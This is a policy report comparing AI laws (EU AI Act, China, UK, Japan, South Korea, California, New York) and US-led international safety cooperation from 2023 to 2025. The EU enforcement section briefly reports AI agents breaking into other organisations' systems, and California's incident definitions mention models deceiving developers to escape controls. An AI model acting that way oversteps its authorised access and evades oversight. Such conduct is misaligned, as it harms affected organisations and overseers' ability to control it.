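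Most of the measured damage was to start-ups, app developers and French firms with about 50 employees. Frontier developers, by contrast, have lawyers and safety teams, and some already do much of the testing that a law would require. There are also so few of them that researchers could hardly form a comparison group. A law that covers only frontier developers would impose no direct duties on most start-ups, but it could still affect them by raising prices or restricting access to the best models. Many start-ups similarly depended on the decisions of large platforms after GDPR.

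The evidence is strongest against rules that place the same duties on small companies as on large ones, leave companies unsure how to comply, or penalise growth. Taking away a popular product also does harm, although researchers disagree about how much it did in Italy. There is no comparable evidence against a clear testing or reporting duty that applies only to frontier developers. They could probably afford it if the tests were quick, but this is inferred from rough calculations, since nobody has measured how such a duty affects research or releases.

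None of these studies measures the harm a rule prevented. Janßen and colleagues valued the missing apps but not the personal data those apps would have collected, and Aghion and colleagues counted lost patents but not what workers gain from a safety committee. This omission could matter much more for frontier AI, because a prevented catastrophe would not appear in figures on deals, apps or patents.

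## National AI laws passed at different moments (2021–2026)

Several governments have placed binding duties on AI developers without waiting for better evidence, but at very different times. The European Union proposed its law before ChatGPT existed. China wrote a separate rule for each new kind of product. Britain promised a law and put it off, and California's governor vetoed one bill and signed a milder one a year later. It is too soon to say which of these approaches made AI safer, but we can see which rules survived, which lawmakers had to change, and which other countries copied.

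### How general-purpose models got into the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by how risky their use is, and the final law keeps this structure. According to the Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, the law now bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The next tier covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets credit. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their training data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. The rules for chatbots and image generators are mostly lighter and require that people be told they are dealing with AI. The law leaves most other systems alone.

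This design assumes that each system has a particular purpose, as a hiring tool does. The model behind ChatGPT can sort job applications, write poems or explain a virus, depending on what the user asks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament wanted the act to regulate the models themselves. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly because they hoped European start-ups such as Mistral would catch up with American companies. Negotiators settled the dispute the next month by adding a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

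The chapter sets two levels of obligations. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, tell companies that build on it what it can do, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines apply these obligations to models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

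The higher threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models or change the number without a new law. This flexibility matters because computing power is a convenient but not very good measure of danger. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but not how capable the model will be. However, if training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 could be matched in 2026 by one that took about 4 × 10^23, far below the threshold.

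Whether that is a problem depends on the danger. The act defines systemic risk partly by comparison with the most advanced models, so it makes some sense for an ability to stop counting as a systemic risk once newer models surpass it. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because better models exist.

### The code of practice

The act's duties for general-purpose models are short and vague, and a code of practice fills in the details. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and they consulted about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. They published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

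A developer that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework that sets out which risks it will look for and how much risk it will accept. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, in many cases with outside evaluators, and sends the EU's AI Office a report on the results before release. It does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

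Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing doesn't give a company full legal protection. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that only a formal European standard creates a legal presumption that a company complies. The Commission has not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

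### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under its plan, the duties would begin six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they were never ready. Members of the European Parliament preferred fixed dates, so that companies could plan, and adopted that position by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

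The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the fixed dates law in July 2026. Duties for the listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. Duties for AI inside products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than first planned.

The rest of the act mostly kept to its timetable. On 2 August 2026 the transparency rules took effect and the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Over 180 organisations have signed a second code, on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies whose generators were already on sale got until 2 December 2026 to add marks that software can detect.

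Some of the amendments made the act stricter. A new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The AI Office also gained sole authority over most AI systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. Other amendments loosened the act. Companies must still support the development of their staff's "AI literacy", but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Mid-sized companies get some of the relief that small ones already had, because lawmakers worried that growing firms would suddenly face the full rules.

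### Why the EU delayed its own law

The official reason for the delay is that the standards weren't ready. The act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for example, and standards set out how engineers should measure and document accuracy. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation. Many member states were also slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

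In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the problem is the act itself, which overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems, and that the omnibus changed little except the dates. On this view, the same complaints will return in 2027. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the technology industry, takes a related position in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). It wanted lawmakers to pass the delay separately and then take their time over the substance, arguing that rushing both together would lock in design flaws for years.

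The amendments give this criticism some support. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because the old one risked treating harmless features as high-risk, and they moved machinery to its own product law because the rules overlapped. The Commission's estimates also suggest that the act was too broad in places. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing, reports that the proposal was meant to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would have come from ending the literacy duty for companies, while the delay accounted for €68 million to €204 million. The final law kept a weaker literacy duty, so the savings are probably smaller.

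These figures deserve some caution. The Commission made no separate impact assessment of the omnibus, arguing that the changes were technical, though Niestadt notes that not everyone accepted this. The political mood had also changed. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had blamed excessive regulation for holding companies back. Some industry groups asked for a longer delay than the Commission proposed, while consumer and civil liberties groups opposed the delay. Brussels might well have postponed the duties for a few months even if the standards had arrived on time.

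There is little evidence that the law came too early in Collingridge's sense, before anyone understood the harm. People knew well before 2021 that hiring and credit systems can discriminate. Lawmakers postponed the rules for these relatively familiar cases but kept the duties for frontier models on schedule, although the evidence there is much thinner. If ignorance about the harm had been the problem, they would have postponed the frontier-model duties instead.

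The high-risk rules were early in the sense that lawmakers fixed a starting date without knowing how long the standards would take. The code for frontier developers took about nine months to draft, but it covers far fewer companies than the high-risk standards and didn't need the formal consensus that standards bodies seek. The missing standards are therefore the best explanation for the delay, while excessive breadth explains several of the other amendments. Because the dates are fixed, the EU could face the same problem again if the remaining standards aren't finished by December 2027.

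### The first enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). It can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and order a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm bulletin *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

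The Commission used these powers almost at once. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and reports that they included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) puts the number of companies that received them in the dozens. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links the requests to these incidents and to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act.

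On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the incidents at the two companies as the law's first real test. In late November the Commission was still gathering information and had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

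Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the act regulates models placed on the European market, but an agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it in California. The EU also depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it. An open letter that Uuk summarises asks EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

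Although the act didn't prevent the break-ins, the EU already had a reporting duty and an office to receive the report when they happened, and within weeks it gained the legal power to demand answers. A government starting from nothing would have needed months or years to create these. This is perhaps the best argument for passing some rules early, and it applies much more to reporting duties than to the high-risk rules the EU postponed.

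### China's narrow measures

China has no general AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, works with other ministries to issue short measures on one kind of product at a time:

- Rules on recommendation algorithms, issued in December 2021, made companies register influential algorithms and let users switch off personalised suggestions.
- Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, followed in November 2022 and required labels on content that could mislead people.
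- Interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A public chatbot that could influence opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before launch.
- Detailed labelling rules took effect in September 2025, with both visible labels and hidden marks in the file.

In December 2025 China's regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, to mention AI safety and support for AI research in general terms. The government included a comprehensive AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans but not in its 2025 plan.

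This approach is fast. China's generative AI measures took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after it. The approach also makes correction easier. The first draft of the measures, in April 2023, required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version, three months later, required companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted research that isn't offered to the public. In this narrow respect, China does better than Europe at following Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable.

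China's AI regulator answers to no elected parliament, so it can move faster. Much of what it regulates is political. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", and a large part of the security assessment checks for forbidden content. China's official safety guidance discusses loss of control and biological weapons, but it is voluntary, and the binding measures contain little about the dangers that worry people most in frontier models. Filing and approval before launch didn't stop Chinese developers from nearly matching American ones, although nobody knows how they would have done without the rules.

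### Britain's postponed bill

Britain took the opposite course from Europe and asked existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea to the late 2010s. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged that many hopes and fears about AI were exaggerated and that its real risks were mundane. A July 2022 policy paper then set out the principle that government should regulate the use of AI, not the technology. It asked regulators to focus on high risks that were not hypothetical and to prefer guidance to new duties.

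The UK government's own AI strategy had warned in 2021 that regulators might contradict each other or overlap under this plan. The plan also left a gap that became more serious after ChatGPT's release, because no regulator was responsible for overseeing the development of models that every sector might use. In 2023 the government set up an AI safety institute, which tests models by agreement with the companies. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill when Ritchie and colleagues wrote a year later. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible, principles-based regulator for frontier AI development.

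Britain's record counts against the simplest version of the claim that market-led policy slows cooperation. It hosted the first international summit on AI safety and built the first AI safety institute without any law on frontier models. A country can apparently lead on shared evidence and joint testing without domestic rules. However, Ritchie and colleagues think Britain's leverage abroad is limited because it lacks America's hold over AI companies, Europe's market and China's economic weight. Its institute also can't make a company hand over a model, so Britain's record is weak evidence about binding limits.

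### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Promotion Act passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September. It created a strategic headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice. The act imposes no fines, so Japan relies on existing laws and on companies' concern for their reputation. This is the most market-led law of the group, although officials may at least learn through investigations when something has gone wrong.

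South Korea's AI Basic Act looks more European. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care, hiring and loans, requires labels on AI-generated content, and makes large foreign companies appoint a representative in Korea. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations have to assess and reduce risks and monitor incidents. But much of the act promotes the industry through data centres, training data and support for small firms. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

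South Korea began to apply its rules for high-impact uses almost two years before the EU will. Its fine of $20,000 means very little to a frontier developer, which suggests that a government can start on time if its requirements are lighter. South Korea may also have learned from Europe's difficulties, since its officials wrote the detailed rules while the EU was debating the omnibus.

### California and New York

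California first tried a strict law, SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely, a written safety plan and yearly outside audits. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for repeated violations.

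Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so a rule based on size could give people a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. These are reasonable objections to a size threshold, although covering every model would have brought in far more small companies. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, partly because these would produce the evidence needed for stricter rules.

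SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, follows that advice. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 53 drops the vetoed bill's duty to hold back a dangerous model, its shutdown requirement and its audits.

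New York also moved from a strict bill to a milder law, but more quickly than California. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, days after President Trump's order against state AI laws, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

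Both states' laws count as early regulation because they passed before anyone had shown that frontier AI had caused a catastrophe. To get them passed, the states dropped controls over model releases and kept disclosure requirements. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for a violation is 300 times as high in Europe as in California. The state laws could still have more effect than their fines alone, because investors, customers and others could use a false safety report as evidence in lawsuits against the developer that published it.

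### The laws side by side

| Law | Date | Trigger | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Proposed 2021, in force 2024 | Concern about rights and product safety | Manage risks, keep records, ensure human oversight | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Added 2022–2023, applied from August 2025 | ChatGPT and similar models | Document all models; test the largest and report incidents | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Enforcement began in August 2026 |
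| China's measures | From December 2021 | One new product at a time | Register, assess security, label content | Mostly warnings, suspension and fines under existing laws | New measures almost every year |
| UK approach | Policy paper 2022 | Wish for rules that favour innovation | None specific to frontier developers | None | Frontier bill promised in 2024, then postponed |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | 2025 | Slow adoption and investment | Cooperate with the government | None | National plan adopted in December 2025 |
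| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Passed 2024, in force January 2026 | Wish to promote AI and build trust | Label content, manage risks of high-impact uses and large models | 30 million won | No fines for at least the first year |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Veto of SB 1047 and an expert report | Publish safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
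| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Concern about frontier models | Similar to SB 53, with faster reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Amended to match California; starts January 2027 |

The date of a law explains little about how well it has lasted. In the EU AI Act, the general-purpose chapter started on time but the high-risk chapter did not. The type of duty a law imposes seems to matter more. Duties to disclose, label and report have mostly survived, while duties that require a regulator to assess a product before it goes on sale have tended to be narrowed or delayed. China is the exception. It can impose a filing requirement for chatbots because companies there have little scope to resist.

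This pattern fits what the innovation studies found about unclear and costly duties. It also fits the explanation that companies lobby hardest against rules that could stop them. Both explanations are probably true, and it's impossible to tell from the laws alone which matters more.

### Which European rules spread

Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues that a rule spreads when a large market enforces it strictly and companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. Europe's AI rules meet these conditions unevenly.

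The EU's duties for frontier models have the best chance of spreading beyond Europe. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it around the world, so a test that it runs for the AI Office also covers customers in Texas or Kenya. Most leading American developers signed the code of practice, despite their own government's dislike of European regulation. But American developers had published voluntary safety frameworks since 2023, and both the European code and California's SB 53 largely build on them. Similar practices in the EU and California may therefore come from the companies rather than from European law, though the EU made those practices harder to abandon.

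Features are easier to separate by region. A company can switch off a tool in Europe, delay its launch there or label only what European users see, so these rules may change products only in Europe.

The EU's risk-based structure has spread to some other laws. Brazil's senate passed a bill with similar categories in December 2024, and Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, also sorts systems by risk. South Korea's list of high-impact uses resembles the EU's. Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems in 2024 and, like the EU, postponed it before it took effect. Canada's comparable bill lapsed in January 2025, and Japan and Britain chose not to follow. The omnibus probably weakens the EU's influence further, because it is hard to recommend duties to another parliament when Europe isn't yet applying them itself.

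The EU's fines and compute threshold have not spread much. California, New York and South Korea use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. That number comes from the American federal order of 2023. The order had more influence on other governments' thresholds than the EU's law did, even though President Trump revoked it in January 2025, after 15 months.

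Labelling AI-generated content is the most widely shared duty, and China introduced it first. South Korea and the EU now require it too, and in October 2025 California moved the start of its own labelling law to 2 August 2026, the date the EU had chosen. Governments with little else in common agree on labels because labels cost little, don't slow development and reveal no secrets. For the same reasons, their agreement is weak evidence of whether they could accept limits on frontier models.

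European leaders don't seem to expect their law to be enough on its own. Uuk cites reporting that the EU is again seeking a global AI pact, which would be less necessary if companies followed European safety rules everywhere.

### What counts as an incident

Common definitions are a more modest form of influence, and the EU sometimes adopts them from elsewhere. The AI Act's definition of an "AI system" closely follows one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents, with 29 items such as what happened, who was harmed and how badly.

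If governments counted the same events, they could compare numbers, notice that a failure in one country had already occurred in another, and let a company send one report to several regulators. So far, their definitions only partly match. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches. California's list of critical safety incidents includes actual catastrophic harm. It also includes stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control, but only if either results in death or injury. A separate item covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

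If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and nobody got hurt, the developer would probably have to send a first report within five days under the European code. In California, the developer might not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer. California requires reports of incidents that do count within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will require a report within 72 hours.

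None of these laws requires governments to share reports with each other. Reports can contain trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, so regulators keep them confidential. From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary without company names, which will help researchers but may come too late to warn anyone.

The G7 countries discussed closer information sharing at their June 2026 summit, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A month earlier, they had updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies voluntarily describe their safety practices, but the leaders' final texts didn't mention it. Sharing incident reports requires no agreement on licences, fines or compute thresholds, so the United States could take part without giving up its market-led policy. It would need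 a federal office to receive such reports, or permission to use the ones that California and New York collect.

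## From the safety summits to the market-first turn (2023–2025)

American policy offers a test of whether market-led AI policy slows international cooperation, because one government changed course on a known date. Comparing national AI laws can't show this because they differ in so many ways. The Biden administration promoted international work on AI safety until 20 January 2025, when the Trump administration took over and put investment and exports first. If market-led policy slows cooperation, joint work should have weakened after that date, most of all where it depended on the United States.

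The two policies differed less at home than this suggests. Biden relied on voluntary promises from companies and an executive order of October 2023, rather than a law on frontier AI. The order required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests, but it didn't give officials the power to stop a release. Comparing the two policies therefore means comparing a mildly regulatory government with a market-led one, which can't show what a strict American law would have achieved abroad.

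### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on a declaration. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Getting both the American and Chinese governments to agree to this was an achievement. But the countries also accepted that national approaches may differ and that they should consider a "pro-innovation" approach. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds only one binding commitment in the declaration, to meet again, but even this is an overstatement, since the signatories wrote only that they looked forward to doing so.

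A smaller group discussed testing the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and the leading Western developers, but not China. Britain's new AI safety institute then had trouble getting access to models. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to allow testing before release, but three had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

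The second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, produced more specific promises. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Their examples were a model that gives meaningful help with a biological or chemical weapon, and one that can evade human oversight. They wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Chinese officials joined the discussions, but China did not sign. Ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' statement, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), also without China.

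Sixteen companies made their own commitments at Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu among them. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, explaining how it would measure its models' risks and what level of risk would lead it to withhold a model. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. The voluntary deadline therefore had some effect, even after American policy had changed.

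### Institutes, and talks with China

Most of the practical cooperation took place between AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit. The following spring they agreed to develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise and look into exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. The American institute was small for this role, with a staff of only about ten research scientists according to Brundage's *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*.

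In November 2024 ten members launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The United States was its first chair, and the other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. The American institute belonged to NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) reports pledges of more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The American share, $3.8 million, was to come from USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed the next year.

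The network's first joint test used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released publicly. Experts from several countries checked the model's general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in different languages. They found that small differences in method can noticeably change the results. This matters for later agreements because governments can't apply a shared danger threshold if the same model passes in one laboratory and fails in another.

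Cooperation with China took place mostly outside these groups. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. The Chinese side complained about American technology restrictions, and the two governments issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, considers these contacts perhaps the most significant part of Biden's AI diplomacy. But neither government offered the other a way to verify that it was keeping the nuclear agreement.

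The only binding AI treaty of this period came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU. The United States was among the first to sign it, in September 2024. According to Kraus, American negotiators had sought exemptions for private companies, which build nearly all frontier models.

### The change of policy

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed a new one to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The delegation to the Paris summit in February included no technical staff from the American safety institute, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025).

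Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers benefit. He also warned governments that America "cannot and will not accept" tighter rules on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. Supporters of light regulation welcomed the speech, and the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of Europe's precautionary approach.

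The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's statement, while China signed it (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 signatories. The statement is a poor measure of whether safety cooperation broke down, although these refusals are often cited as the moment it did. The statement was mainly about open access, jobs, competition and the environment, and it contained none of the danger thresholds that ministers had promised at Seoul. British officials objected that it had too little on national security and global governance. The two countries refused for different reasons, and signing would not have committed either of them to much.

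Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the summit and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kraus notes that its new tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Foreign regulators may be less open with a testing partner that also has to oppose their rules.

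The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, argues that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and that "too many" international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation. But it also tells CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which gives the United Nations a central role and calls for common standards, joint work on risks and help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

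China's plan sounds much more cooperative, but neither plan limits what a developer may build. Chinese leaders also talk about AI as a contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Xi's 2018 order to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and it interprets China's position on global governance as a warning against any framework that would contain its progress. China would probably have resisted binding limits whoever was US president.

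Meanwhile, American opponents of AI regulation tried to stop the states from acting. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, but Trump returned to the idea with his December order. Congress had no federal safety law to replace the state laws. If the moratorium had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53, and the American government could not have cited any domestic duty on frontier developers when asking other countries to impose one.

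### What stopped and what continued

| Form of cooperation | Stopped or shrank in 2025 | Continued | Only words from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | American support for the *International AI Safety Report* | The report itself, and meetings of the institute network | Little, since a report needs few promises |
| Joint testing | American leadership of the network and its tests | Tests by other members, and British–American work with some developers | The promise that every major developer would give early access |
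| Common standards | The reporting duty in Biden's order | Company safety frameworks and guidance on test methods | Shared danger thresholds |
| Binding limits | Nothing, because no agreement limited frontier developers | The US–China promise on nuclear decisions, as far as anyone knows | Bletchley's call to act on catastrophic risks |
| Verification | Nothing | Nothing between governments | Nobody promised any |

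Joint testing is the best place to look for an effect, because the United States had taken part in it. American experts helped lead the first test in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which checked whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names all the participants in the second test, and the United States is not among them.

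It was also absent from the third test, in July 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* calls the network's largest so far. The test covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Testers gave them about 1,500 tasks, in nine languages, that could lead to fraud or leaks of private information. The safer of two models behaved acceptably in at most 57% of the tasks in any language, compared with up to 99% in an earlier test of ordinary conversation, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different models and questions. The other members could clearly do useful work without the Americans, although they tested models already available and not the next generation.

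The United States stayed in the network. Its representatives attended a meeting in Vancouver that same month, according to the Australian government. In December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* still lists the United States as a member. The network finished its first guidance for outside testers in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as building on earlier publications, most notably one from NIST.

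American and British testers also continued to work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. The United States therefore still contributed methods, although it gave up its leading role and apparently stopped taking part in the network's published tests. This is a real loss, though smaller than the speeches in Paris suggested. The test could reveal almost no other kind of loss, because in 2024 there were no binding limits or inspections for a change of policy to end.

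### Other reasons for the decline

Trump's return to office in January 2025 changed US foreign policy as well as AI policy. In his first term he had withdrawn, or moved to withdraw, from the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and the Iran nuclear deal. Kraus sees a general distrust of multilateral work, which in 2025 also led to tariffs on allies and cuts in foreign aid. A president with these views might have lost interest in the institute network even if he had favoured strict AI rules at home. Because both changes came at the same time, a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

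DeepSeek is a weaker explanation. The Chinese company released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 performed close to the best American models at an apparently much lower cost, and a week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost a record amount of market value. The title of Cyprus Mail's *Trump, DeepSeek in focus as nations gather at Paris AI summit* (2025) indicates that the shock was on many minds before the summit. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited the shock to defend the repeal of Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same. But the decision came first; Brundage had listed repeal as a likely step before Trump's AI agenda was known. DeepSeek probably made the new policy easier to justify and harder to reverse.

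Distrust between the United States and China goes back further still. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China from 2022 and tightened the rules in December 2024. During Biden's presidency, China was not part of the testing statement at Bletchley, either government agreement at Seoul, or the institute network. Because the two countries that matter most for frontier AI were already cooperating so little, January 2025 was not much of a turning point in their cooperation.

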